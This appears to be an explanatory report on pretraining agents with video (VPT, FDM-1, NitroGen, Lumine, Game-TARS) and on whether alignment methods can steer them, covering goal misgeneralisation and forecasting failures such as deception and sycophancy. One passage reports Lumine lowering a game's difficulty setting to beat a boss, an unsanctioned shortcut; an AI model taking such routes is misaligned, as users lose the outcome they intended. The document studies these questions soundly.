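# Whether pretraining on video yields general learners, and whether alignment methods steer them

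## The claims about video pretraining, and what they mean

Video pretraining means training a model on a large body of video before training it for a particular task. Several companies now use it to build agents, which are systems that repeatedly observe their surroundings and act on them. Some of these agents are meant to operate computers and others to control robots. The companies hope that a model exposed to millions of hours of people working, playing and moving about will cope with situations nobody prepared it for. This raises the questions of how well such agents generalise, meaning how well they perform in situations unlike their training data, and whether developers can steer them so that they still pursue the intended goals in those situations.

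A company of six people in San Francisco has taken a position on both. Its position appears in Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update*, a short post about $75 million of new investment. The news came out on 30 April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models* (2026). The post contains four claims that are easy to run together:

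1. Video pretraining can scale up what agents are able to do. The company expects "superhuman performance on general computer tasks", much as language models have reached on coding.
2. To transform civilisation, models must generalise far outside their training data, exploring new environments and building skills there.
3. Today's alignment techniques are not good enough to steer, "predictably and safely", a model that can learn as well as a person does.
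4. Researchers can study small versions of that steering problem in controlled environments.

Standard Intelligence does not claim that video pretraining alone produces a general learner, an agent that explores unfamiliar environments and builds new skills there. It links video to its FDM models, which learn to operate a computer from screen recordings. It places general learners under "blue-sky research" and calls their abilities a substantial shift from the way developers train models today. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company's post introducing FDM-1, the first FDM model, says that many technical problems remain before aligned general learners can exist. Sequoia, which has a financial stake in the company, makes a much stronger claim in *Standard Intelligence*, where it describes the bet as feeding a model the raw stream of computer use and letting "the generality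 emerge from the data".

The claim that transformative AI must generalise so far is disputable. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which builds tests of machine reasoning, observes that reasoning models can already automate any domain where they have enough background knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. It also reports that such agents are widely recognised as going to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. On that path, companies pay for data and checks one domain at a time, and no model needs to learn much by itself. The Foundation considers this too expensive for many uses and doubts that it leads to paradigm-shifting inventions. Whether transformative AI must generalise so far therefore depends on which effects one counts as transformative.

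The claim about alignment concerns a kind of model that the company has not yet built, and the post offers no evidence for it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the small controlled environments, and on whether findings from small agents also apply to large ones.

### The basic vocabulary

A model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, and training adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on a task. Pretraining uses a large amount of data and a broad task, such as predicting the next word of a text or the next frame of a video. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of data that developers choose for a particular purpose.

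A policy is the part of an agent that maps the agent's observations to its next action. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, writes it as π(a | s), the probability of each action *a* in a state *s*. One way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, which needs a record of actions because the policy learns to predict the action that a recorded person took. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to more reward. This requires somebody to decide what earns a reward. Formally, the agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less.

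A world model predicts what will come next, often given an action. This can be written as p(s′ | s, a), the probability of a next state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*. The model does not choose actions itself. An agent can use it to compare the likely results of several actions and take the best, but the standard for judging which is best has to come from outside the model.

An alignment method is a procedure meant to make a model pursue the goals and keep to the limits that its developers intend. Developers mostly do this by fine-tuning the model on approved behaviour or rewarding it for behaviour that people prefer. Fine-tuning and rewards also teach skills, which is one reason people confuse better performance with better alignment.

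### How far an agent generalises

"Out of distribution" means unlike the training data, and the phrase carries little information until one adds in what respect. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, call the measurement of generalisation "the Wild West of modern robotics", because each group picks its own tests. Their remedy is to start from a base task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and change one thing at a time: what the camera sees, what the instruction asks for, or what movement the job requires. With the same carrot, five levels of generalisation look roughly like this:

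| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Scene | The worktop has a different colour and a kettle stands nearby. The old movements still work. |
| Combination of known parts | Training included carrots going onto plates and cups going into the sink. Now the carrot has to go into the sink. |
| Task | The instruction is to peel the carrot, and the robot's training included no peeling. |
| Game or robot body | A five-fingered hand replaces the gripper. Or an agent that learned one video game starts another, with other rules and controls. |
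| Skill acquired by the agent's own exploration | The robot meets an unfamiliar device, tries things out, discovers how it works and can use it from then on. |

The order is approximate. A slightly longer gripper counts as a new body but may cause less trouble than a new task. Performance can also differ sharply between neighbouring levels. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) reports such a gap for a small model solving Sudoku-like puzzles. Every puzzle followed a fixed base rule plus two to four extra rules from a pool of 49, and the model received either a symbolic description of the extra rules or two solved examples. On new combinations of familiar rules, it solved 99% of puzzles with the description and 95% with the examples. A second test used new rules whose components had never occurred together in training. With the description, the model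 did worse on this test than a model given no information about the rules, while the examples still helped. Both tests could be described as "new puzzles", but Gangloff and Hůla attribute the difference in results to which components had appeared together in training, not to the size of the model.

The last row of the table is a different kind of claim from the others. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a program, because its developers may have built the skill in or supplied enormous amounts of practice data. An agent that can design a gear and steer a car has shown two skills, and showing more would not by itself establish that it is good at acquiring new ones. Chollet's scale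 runs from local generalisation (new examples of a known task) through broad generalisation (a whole family of related tasks, such as making coffee in any kitchen) to extreme generalisation (new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before).

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test something close to that last row. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and receives no instructions. It has to work out what its controls do and what counts as winning, then win in about as few moves as a person would need. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Current AI can thus learn an unfamiliar game by exploring it, although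 the 37-point gap between the two harnesses makes it hard to say how much of the result is due to the model. The games are also turn-based, so they don't test the fast, continuous control that video is supposed to teach.

A result's place on the scale depends on what was in the training data, which is hard to know when the corpus is the size of the internet. While testing Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier set of puzzles, the Foundation noticed that the model used the puzzles' usual code of numbers for colours, though the prompt had never mentioned it. The most likely explanation is that the training data included many such puzzles. The same could happen with video, where a task that looks new to the tester may have appeared in thousands of clips.

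### Abilities and goals

Suppose a child lays the table every evening for a family of four, and one evening two guests are coming. She might fail because she cannot find the extra chairs or drops the plates, in which case her ability has not carried over to the new situation. Or she might quickly and neatly lay four places, having learned "lay four places" when her parents meant "lay a place for everyone who is eating". Both goals fitted all the earlier evenings equally well, so watching her then could not have shown which one she had learned.

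*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) calls the first failure capability misgeneralisation and the second goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) had already defined goal misgeneralisation for reinforcement learning as the case where an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, and had demonstrated it in small games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) widened the definition to any kind of learning and added the condition that the model must have been capable of achieving the intended goal, so a child who could not count to six would not qualify.

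The distinction matters because fixing one failure can make the other worse. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a world model and scores the predicted outcomes with a separate reward model. A better world model makes the agent more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal. Evidence that video pretraining extends an agent's abilities is therefore not evidence about its goals, and greater ability makes wrong goals more harmful.

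### What "predictably" adds

Steering succeeds if the agent behaves as intended in a new situation. It is predictable if the developers could have forecast that behaviour before testing the agent there. If steering succeeds but the developers had no grounds for expecting it to, they have little reason for confidence about the next new situation.

*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for language models, opens with a comparison of two self-driving systems. One performs better in typical driving conditions, but the other is safer because people can anticipate when it will fail. Standard Intelligence asks for steering that is both predictable and safe. It needs to ask for both, because a system that always fails is also perfectly predictable.

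*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows with a formal model that several different internal pictures of the world can fit everything an observer has seen an AI do. These pictures can lead to different decisions once conditions change, so an observer can predict only so much from behaviour alone. The observer may still be able to rule out decisions that would be poor under every picture that fits the evidence, and ruling out the dangerous ones may be enough.

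Researchers have begun to measure how good such forecasts are for language models. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forecasters could predict if fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy, noticeably more common. Leading models that read a sample of the data and gave a probability did little better than chance. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on AUROC, the probability that a forecaster ranks a case where the failure emerged above one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. The paper's own system reached 0.80. It used one model to read the dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly the data would push the target model towards misbehaviour, then combined those ratings with the failure's usual frequency and the target model's prior tendency in a simple statistical formula. On a test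 where half the cases were failures, the system was right about 70% of the time.

That is real foresight, though well short of what a safety case would need. The task was hard because the forecaster had to make its predictions before training, whereas a developer can inspect the finished agent. In other respects it was easy, because Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions rather than with an agent acting in an unfamiliar environment.

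### Why companies bet on video, and the main reason for doubt

The simplest argument for video is that there is so much of it. Standard Intelligence says that the largest open dataset of recorded computer actions is under 20 hours long, while people have put millions of hours of film editing, live coding and game play online. Robotics has the same shortage. Runway, a company known for video generation, announced a robot model in *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), which contrasts scarce and expensive robot data with "effectively limitless" video. Both companies are arguing for their own approach, but McCarthy and colleagues also found that the largest open robot dataset was far smaller and less varied than internet video.

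Video also records skills that people seldom write down. A film of a cook folding in egg whites, for example, shows details that a recipe leaves out, such as the turn of the wrist and what the cook does when the mixture starts to collapse. *ZimaBlue* (2026), a paper on pretraining robots with video, says such footage includes tool use, physical contact and recovery from failure. McCarthy and colleagues explain how this might help a robot with a task that its own data never covered. Suppose that data includes most of the elementary movements, such as grasping and lifting, and that internet video shows people carrying out the whole task. The robot could then get most of what it needs by learning the steps from the video and how to execute them from its own data, provided that a training method can combine the two.

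The main reason for doubt is that video usually lacks the information a policy learns from. An ordinary clip has no record of the actions that produced it. McCarthy and colleagues note that robot actions generally cannot be added afterwards, because humans and robots do not share a set of movements. Video also lacks forces and touch, and it is often unclear which changes the person caused. A model may therefore become very good at predicting video without becoming good at acting. *Action Images* (2026) identifies this gap between how well video models generalise and how well policies do as a central bottleneck in robotics.

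Actions are the part of the problem that is easier to solve. Some companies already have action-labelled video, and The Robot Report writes that General Intuition trains its models on it. On a computer screen, the effect of an action often shows what the action was. For example, a "K" that appears in a document almost certainly came from the K key. An inverse dynamics model can infer actions this way at scale, using the frames before and after each one.

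Intentions and rewards are harder to recover from video. When a person on a recording closes a document, she may have finished, given up or clicked the wrong button, and the frames can look identical in all three cases. The footage also doesn't show whether she performed well or poorly. Even if a policy copies her actions accurately, its developers may not know what it will do in situations where those possible reasons would lead to different actions.

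## Learning to act by copying people on video

Behaviour cloning needs recorded actions, which ordinary video lacks. The usual way to supply them has three steps:

1. Pay people to play a game or use a computer while software records the screen together with every key press and mouse movement. This yields a small set of videos with known actions.
2. Train an inverse dynamics model, or "labeller" for short, on that set.
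3. Run the labeller over a large body of ordinary video, then clone the inferred actions as if somebody had recorded them.

This recipe only makes sense if labelling is a good deal easier than acting.

### Why labelling is easier than acting

The labeller estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), the probability of the action *a* at time *t* given every frame *o* of the clip. The policy estimates π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), which is conditioned only on the frames up to time *t*, because an agent cannot see future frames while it is acting.

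Standard Intelligence uses the copy command to explain why its labeller works on long stretches of footage. Suppose someone selects a sentence and presses the keys for "copy", which changes nothing on the screen. Twenty seconds later, the same sentence appears in another document. A labeller with access to the whole clip can mark the earlier moment as a copy command, since the paste would otherwise be hard to explain. A policy at that earlier moment has only the selected sentence as evidence, and the person might be about to copy, delete or italicise it.

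The labeller therefore mostly has to learn how the software responds to keys, while the policy has to learn what people are likely to do next, which varies far more. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI project that first used the recipe on a very large scale. In its experiments, the labeller was about a hundred times more data-efficient than a policy cloned from the same recordings.

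*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) built a labeller for many different games and tested how its accuracy changed with the amount of future video it was given. With no future frames, it got 39% of key presses right, and its estimates of horizontal mouse movement hardly correlated with the real ones (0.11). Adding the next tenth of a second of video raised these figures to 73% and 0.80.

The same effect can ruin a policy by accident. *Game-TARS* (2025), a ByteDance paper about a model that plays many games, reports that small delays in the recording software made key presses lag behind the frames. In such data, the effect of an action is already on the screen when the policy has to predict the action. The policy can then score well in training by inferring the action from its effect, but do badly in use, when the effect hasn't happened yet. The developers fixed this by tracking the cursor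 in the footage and shifting the recorded inputs to match.

Once the labels exist, behavioural cloning trains the policy to minimise −Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where aₜ is the action the labeller inferred at time t. This loss is higher when the policy gives those actions a lower probability, but it doesn't measure whether they were good.

A labeller can also be trained without recorded inputs. *Pixels to Play* (2025), another paper on game-playing models, distinguishes labellers that infer real keys from labellers that infer latent actions, which are abstract codes. To produce these codes, one network compresses the difference between neighbouring frames into a short code, and a second network learns to predict the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Because the code is short, it tends to record the kind of change ("everything shifted left") and little else. Developers then use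 a small labelled set to link codes to real actions. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called LAPO learned codes from 8 million frames of simple games, and one called Genie from 30,000 hours of video. It adds that the codes lead an agent to behave like the examples but need not correspond to the keys people pressed. In busy scenes, a code may also describe a change that the person in the video did not cause.

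### VPT: cloning, then rewards

Baker and colleagues worked with Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. They found about 270,000 hours of video online, and filtering out footage with webcam windows, channel logos or the wrong game mode left about 70,000. They trained their labeller on 1,962 hours of play by paid players. On recordings held back for testing, it predicted key presses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Far less paid play would have been enough, because policies cloned from the labels hardly improved once the labeller had more than 100 hours to learn from. Baker and colleagues put the cost of that much data at about $2,000.

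The cloned policy used an ordinary mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second, which makes even simple tasks hard to discover by chance. To collect one log, a player already facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 actions in a row. An agent that pressed it at random half the time would have a one in 2⁶⁰ chance of succeeding, so reinforcement learning would almost never receive a reward for logs. The cloned policy chopped down trees without any reward. It also turned logs into planks, swam, hunted animals, and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself.

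But the policy did these things unreliably, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, against 5.44 for the paid players. Further cloning on a narrower set of videos helped. Training on web videos of people starting new games multiplied the number of crafting tables by 2.5 but produced no new behaviour. Training on recordings of paid players building a house in ten minutes multiplied it by 213, and the policy began to make wooden and stone tools.

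The last stage was reinforcement learning. The researchers set the goal of obtaining a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, something that takes a skilled player more than twenty minutes more often than not, and gave a reward for each item on the way. The starting point decided how far an agent got:

- An agent with random initial values earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.
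- An agent that started from the cloned policy learned everything up to mining iron ore and crafting furnaces, but it failed to smelt the iron.
- An agent that started from the cloned policy after further cloning on early-game videos made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal managed these in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes.

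Even the third agent needed a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained policy's behaviour. Without it, the agent never got past making crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think that while it was learning to chop wood for reward, it forgot skills it would need later, such as making a pickaxe, before it could be rewarded for them. They explain the second agent's failure in a similar way. The videos did include people smelting iron, but the cloned policy was so unlikely to do it, even with the right materials, that the reward never reinforced it.

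Pretraining on video made useful behaviours likely enough for rewards to reinforce them. Training with rewards then made those behaviours reliable, joined them into a long sequence, and supplied the goal. Before that stage, nobody could instruct the policy to make a diamond pickaxe or do anything else, because its only input was past frames. A preliminary version that also received the videos' captions was, in the paper's words, "weakly steerable".

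After seven passes through the web videos, the policy's results in the game did not fall, and it kept becoming a better starting point for further cloning. Over the same period, it became steadily worse at predicting the actions in the paid players' recordings, which alone would have suggested that training had started to do harm. Baker and colleagues write that such mismatches between loss and performance often slowed their progress. If loss, the standard training measure, could not predict how well the policy would play a familiar game, it would be a poor guide to what a policy does in a new setting.

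### FDM-1: the same recipe for computers

Standard Intelligence extended this approach from one game to computer use in general. It trained the labeller for FDM-1 on 40,000 hours of screen recordings from contractors, about twenty times as much as VPT's labeller used. The company has 11 million hours of unlabelled recordings. It trained FDM-1 on part of this corpus but does not say how much.

The "forward dynamics model" in FDM-1 is a policy, because it receives earlier frames and actions and predicts the next *action*. The name is misleading, since the term usually refers to a world model.

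The labeller uses a form of masked diffusion. It receives all the frames of a clip, with a blank for each unknown action, and estimates the probabilities for every blank at once. It keeps the answers with the highest confidence and uses them to re-estimate the remaining blanks, over 16 rounds. For example, it can fill in a typed letter early because the letter appears on the screen, while a copy command is easier to infer once the paste has been filled in. Standard Intelligence also tried a simpler training objective, but typing errors in the resulting labels were extremely common.

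The second component is a video encoder, which turns frames into tokens, the units that the policy takes in. Screen recordings are hard to compress because the amount of information varies so much. A cursor crossing an empty desktop carries almost none, while a scrolling page of text carries a lot. An encoder that uses the same number of tokens for every frame either wastes space on the desktop or loses words from the page. The company trained its encoder to predict hidden parts of the data, and says it fits an hour and 40 minutes of video at 30 frames per second into one million tokens. It estimates that common vision-language models use that many for one minute. VPT's policy had only six seconds of context, which might be enough for chopping wood but not for working on a spreadsheet.

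FDM-1 outputs each key press, key release and scroll step as one token. Mouse movements are harder to represent as tokens, since a mouse can move any number of pixels between two frames. The company splits each movement into a horizontal and a vertical part and sorts each part into one of 49 ranges, which are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. The policy also predicts where the next click will land, which makes the cursor's path more accurate.

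Unlike most agents that use computers, FDM-1 did not start from a language model and does not write out any reasoning before it acts. Its training did include about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, though, mainly so that it can learn to follow instructions later.

The company trained policies on inferred actions and on recorded ones, then tested them with 5,000 attempts per task at every stage of training. Training on inferred actions gave better results in hitting targets with the mouse, operating interfaces and a test of memory for symbols. It also improved performance in typing and verbal tests, but more slowly than training on recorded actions, which the company attributes to errors by the labeller. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of label quality from that of data variety, because the inferred actions came from a far larger corpus, while the policy trained on recorded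 actions soon began to see the same data again. It does show that the inferred labels are good enough to learn from, at least for the mouse.

In the most striking demonstration, FDM-1 steered a real car around a block in San Francisco by pressing arrow keys in a web interface, after fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data. The published measurement covers only how often the model predicted the driver's key among three options (left, right or nothing). FDM-1 began at 50%, clearly above a model that had the same video encoder but no pretraining on internet video, and it also improved faster with more data. Random guessing would give 33%, and always answering "nothing" could do better than that on a straight road. There are no figures for completed trips or for how often a person had to take over. The result is evidence that pretraining on screen recordings gives a useful head start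 on a very different task, but it doesn't show how well FDM-1 drives.

In two other demonstrations, the model shapes a gear in Blender, a 3D design program, and finds a bug in a mock banking app by visiting as many different states of the app as it can. The gear demonstration relied on small virtual computers that the company built for evaluation. They can save and copy their complete state, so thousands of attempts can start from the same screen. Up to 80,000 of them run together, making over a million attempts per hour. They also keep the delay between screen and action down to 11 milliseconds, because the training data contained no lag and lag would put the model out of distribution. Restarting from a saved state is an excellent way to measure a policy, but a demonstration made with its help doesn't show how often a single uninterrupted attempt would succeed.

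When Standard Intelligence announced its funding in April 2026, it said the money would let it scale this work up by "several orders of magnitude of compute". FDM-1 still appears to be the only model in the series with published results. The company had argued that agents built on vision-language models and screenshots could not handle long tasks or scale to competence. But by September, Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, had judged from his own everyday examples that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had mostly solved computer use. That is one consultant's blog, but it counts against the idea that competent computer agents need video pretraining. The case for video is now stronger for continuous control, such as drawing, 3D modelling or driving, than for filling in forms.

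### NitroGen: a thousand games and two left out

Some video game players display a picture of their controller in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) gathered 71,000 hours of this footage for *NitroGen* because the display provides action labels. Their software finds the controller by comparing frames with about 300 templates, and a model then reads the buttons and joystick positions. They trained the model on 8 million artificial frames with known button and joystick positions. Tested against real recordings, it read buttons with 96% accuracy and explained 84% of the variation in joystick position.

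The researchers covered the controller shown in the corner of each video so that the policy could not read the player's actions from it. They also discarded stretches in which the player was idle for more than half the time, because the policy had learned to do nothing too often. This left 40,000 hours from over 1,000 games. Fifteen games have more than 1,000 hours each and together make up over a third of the total. Action role-playing games are the largest genre.

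The resulting policy takes a single frame and produces the next 16 actions. Without any fine-tuning, it completed a fair share of 30 tasks in ten commercial games, including fighting, reaching a location and challenges specific to one game. Some games had fixed levels that could have appeared in the training videos, while others generated new levels each time. Magne and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the two groups, so the policy was not simply replaying memorised routes. However, it attempted each task only five times, and the game paused while it computed its next actions.

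For the harder test, the researchers left one game out of pretraining, fine-tuned the policy on a limited amount of play from that game, and compared it with an identical model that had only the fine-tuning data. They did this for two games. Pretraining improved the completion rate by 10% on average in a roguelike (a game of randomly generated levels) seen from above, and by 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. With 30 hours of fine-tuning data, the gains in the second game depended on the kind of task:

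| Task in the held-out action role-playing game | Relative gain from pretraining |
|---|---|
| Combat | 52% |
| Navigation | 25% |
| Mechanics specific to that game | 5% |

These are relative gains. A rise from 25 successes in 100 attempts to 38 would be a gain of 52%.

The pretraining seems to have transferred familiar skills. It helped a lot with combat and navigation, which work similarly in many games. It helped least with what was peculiar to the new game, where an ability to learn new skills would have been most visible. Magne and colleagues similarly conclude that game-specific mechanics still need targeted training. The smaller gain on the roguelike also fits this explanation, since its style and rules were rarer in the training videos.

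NitroGen's set-up could not have revealed a general learner. People had already demonstrated the held-out game in the fine-tuning data, so the policy never had to discover how the game worked. The policy also sees only one frame at a time, so it has no record of its earlier actions or their effects. If pulling a lever opens a door in one room, it can't use that knowledge in the next. On the levels of generalisation set out earlier, NitroGen provides evidence about new games after fine-tuning, but not about skills the agent acquires through its own exploration.

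### When the labeller meets an unfamiliar game

VPT's labeller worked only on Minecraft. To use all kinds of video, a labeller has to handle software that wasn't in its training set, and the policy learns to copy the labeller's mistakes as if a person had made them.

To test this, Choi and colleagues recorded 335 hours of play across 31 games, trained one labeller on the recordings, and ran it on two unfamiliar games. In *Ogu and the Secret Forest*, a 2D game, it got 28% of key presses right, which is poor but better than the 12% from a labeller trained for that one game. For the shooter *Battlefield 6*, the paper's text gives 63% accuracy, a figure that Pillai and colleagues repeat, but its results table gives 48% without extra training and 59% after fine-tuning on the game. A labeller trained for that game reached 62%. The general labeller also overestimated mouse movements in *Battlefield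 6* about threefold, because it had no information about the player's sensitivity setting. Adding a short sample of labelled play at the start of the clip corrected this almost completely.

Choi and colleagues then used the labeller on over 1,000 hours of gameplay from YouTube, and tested whether the extra data helped a policy for robots. The success rate rose from 75% to 83% in a simulated navigation benchmark. In a simulated manipulation benchmark it fell from 97% to 92%, which was still better than the 85% of a model not trained on games. Choi and colleagues suspect that picking things up needs precise supervision, and that navigation gains more from variety. If they are right, a policy can learn roughly where to go from noisy labels more easily than exactly how to move. FDM-1's slower progress in typing would fit this, because a single wrong key spoils a word.

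A labeller's average score can hide its worst errors. In the racing game *Trackmania*, players press the key for "forward" about four times as often as the keys for left or right, so a labeller that always answers "forward" gets a fairly high accuracy. Pillai and colleagues therefore scored each key separately with F1, which combines the share of predicted presses that were real with the share of real presses that the labeller found. Their best *Trackmania* model had an accuracy of 94% but an average F1 of 0.79. The same design, trained from scratch on the shooter *Cyberpunk 2077*, had an accuracy of 91% and an average F1 of 0.62. They cite VideoAgentTrek, a labeller for ordinary computer use, as a more extreme case. It scored 0.78 overall and 0.86 for scrolling, but 0.14 for key presses.

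When a car stuck against a barrier was reversing to the right, the camera's movement led the labeller to label the action "forward and left". The labeller also failed to detect a driver braking in mid-air, where braking has no visible effect. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, the labeller twice mistook walking backwards for walking forwards. These models were trained on an hour of data or less, so many of the errors would probably disappear with more. The braking error would remain, at least with such short clips, because the frames barely show whether the driver is braking.

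When the picture is ambiguous, a labeller can guess what players usually do. Pillai and colleagues suspect that theirs did so, because it was only slightly more accurate than policies that predict keys without seeing later frames, but they regard this as unconfirmed. It would matter for steering as well as for skill. Departures from habit, such as braking where most people accelerate, can reveal most about what a person is trying to do, and a labeller that guesses the usual action would mislabel some of them.

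Another problem for robots is that a human hand has no joint motors to label. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) addresses this by turning footage of a person into synthetic footage of a robot doing the same thing. An inverse dynamics model trained on remotely controlled robots then infers the joint movements. The model located the wrist less accurately than a direct reconstruction of the human hand did, so the researchers took the wrist position from the reconstruction and only the finger joints from the model.

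### Starting from a model that already knows language

Two ByteDance projects instead start with a vision-language model and train it on gameplay with recorded inputs, so neither needs a labeller for its main data. This excludes most of the world's video, but the action data is cleaner and the model already knows a great deal from images and text.

*Lumine* (2025) describes the narrower of the two. Its model trained on 1,731 hours of a single game, *Genshin Impact*, then on 200 hours paired with instructions and 15 hours paired with written reasoning. It receives five frames per second, outputs key presses at 30 per second, and writes a short piece of reasoning only when the situation seems to call for it. The developers then ran it, without further training, in three games that were not part of its gameplay data:

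| Game | Main difference from *Genshin Impact* | Result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wuthering Waves* | Similar genre and controls | First two missions in 107 minutes (new human players: 101) | Misread the on-screen prompt for the F key as E |
| *Honkai: Star Rail* | Turn-based fights, no jumping | First chapter and the start of the second in 7 hours (new human players: 4.7) | Kept trying to jump across gaps |
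| *Black Myth: Wukong* | Realistic graphics, much harder fights | Basic movement and combat, but no longer tasks | Took scenes without a status display for film sequences, and waited |

This goes further than NitroGen's test, since nobody fine-tuned the model on the new games. It is still hard to say how much the gameplay data contributed to the result. *Wuthering Waves* came out after the vision-language model's knowledge cutoff, so its training data can't have covered the game, but the model could use the on-screen instructions and had general information about quests. The errors clearly come from *Genshin Impact*, and the model called characters by the names of their counterparts in that game. In *Honkai: Star Rail* it sometimes found another way round a gap, but more often it returned to the same spot and tried to jump again. *Lumine* attributes part of this to a memory of 20 frames,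 or four seconds. Skills carry over well when the new game resembles the old one, but where it doesn't, we would expect a general learner to drop the habit after a few failures.

*Game-TARS* trained a model on over 500 billion tokens, including more than 20,000 hours of play and general image and text data. Some of the players had to think aloud as they played, which provided reasoning to go with their actions. Adding data from other games raised the success rate on Minecraft tasks from 42% to 65%, and adding image, text and other agent data raised it to 72%. In four unfamiliar browser games, the model came close to people who were also playing for the first time, and it beat them in two. However, the games paused while the model was computing, and each score was the best of several attempts. In the shooter *Doom*, the model scored higher on almost all maps than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and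 Claude 4 Sonnet, general models from 2025 that have long since had successors.

Old habits caused trouble here too. If the instructions said that the up arrow meant "jump", the model might still press the space bar, because that was the jump key in most games it had learned from. The developers therefore shuffled the keys during fine-tuning and stated each key's current meaning in the instructions, so that memorised keys no longer worked. This is a small case of successful steering, in which the developers identified a habit in advance and designed training data to break it.

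### What copying leaves out

A cloned policy learns from the situations that people got into. Its own small mistakes lead to other situations, where it has less training data and makes more mistakes. Suppose it slips with probability ε at each step, and a slip takes it so far from its training data that the rest of the attempt is lost. An attempt of T steps then loses about εT²/2 steps on average, as long as εT is small. With one slip in 10,000 steps, an attempt of 1,000 steps (50 seconds at VPT's speed) loses 50 steps on average, and an attempt of 2,000 steps loses 200. If the policy could recover from each slip within a fixed number of steps, doubling the length would only double the loss instead of quadrupling it.

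It is therefore worth teaching agents to recover from mistakes, and untidy video is useful for this. Footage of players wandering about and making odd moves was deliberately kept in Lumine's training data, because these rare situations made the model more robust. Reinforcement learning deals with the problem more directly, since the agent practises in the situations its own mistakes create.

A cloned policy can also learn the wrong thing from correct data. In the recordings for Game-TARS, over 90% of actions repeated the previous one. A policy can predict most of such a recording by repeating itself, without learning what in the scene calls for a change. Researchers call this causal confusion. To counter it, the developers halved the weight of a repeated action with each repetition. Compared with ordinary training, overall accuracy, the usual measure, fell from 59% to 47%, but accuracy on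 the steps where the action changed rose from 12% to 39%. The success rate in Minecraft fights also rose, from 15% to 22%.

Copying people also sets a target at the human level, because cloning trains a policy to match what people did, including their detours and errors. A machine may still beat people through speed or consistency, but *Lumine* lists learning from recordings alone as a limit on surpassing human performance and proposes reinforcement learning as the next step. Similarly, VPT's agent overtook the paid players at making iron pickaxes only after training with rewards. Standard Intelligence hopes for superhuman computer use, which probably requires a similar stage after video training, and someone will have to choose the rewards for it.

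The remaining gap concerns the intentions that video does not record. Let *g* stand for what the person on the video was trying to do. What a cloned policy learns can then be written as

π(a | o) = Σ_g p(g | o) · p(a | o, g),

where *o* stands for the frames so far. The policy's behaviour is a mixture of what people with different intentions would do, weighted by how common each intention is among people whose screens looked like this. The labeller supplies *a* but not *g*, so even a perfect one would leave the two factors on the right tangled together, and very different combinations of them can produce the same actions throughout the training data.

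This may do no harm in familiar situations. Magne and colleagues chose tasks for NitroGen whose aim is obvious from the opening image, which might show an enemy standing in front of the player. In an unfamiliar situation, the policy still acts on some weighting of intentions, which its developers never specified and cannot directly inspect. During its chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*, Lumine repeatedly lost to the final boss, then lowered the game's difficulty setting and won. Many people would do the same, but others would consider it cheating. Lumine could not have learned from the recordings whether a user would have wanted it to do this.

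## Predicting video and action together in robots

Inferring action labels from video works for keyboard and mouse actions, but footage of human hands contains no motor commands to infer. World-action models, which build on video generators, use such footage to learn to predict what will happen next. They need recorded actions only for the robot itself.

### From a video generator to a robot policy

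Training has two main stages. In the first, a generator learns from a huge and varied collection of clips to continue a video from an opening image and a short description. Robot developers often use an existing generator instead of training their own. In the second stage, they add a component for actions and train the combined model on recordings of robots that people control remotely. Each recording contains camera frames, motor commands and an instruction such as "fold the shirt". The model learns to predict the next frames and commands together.

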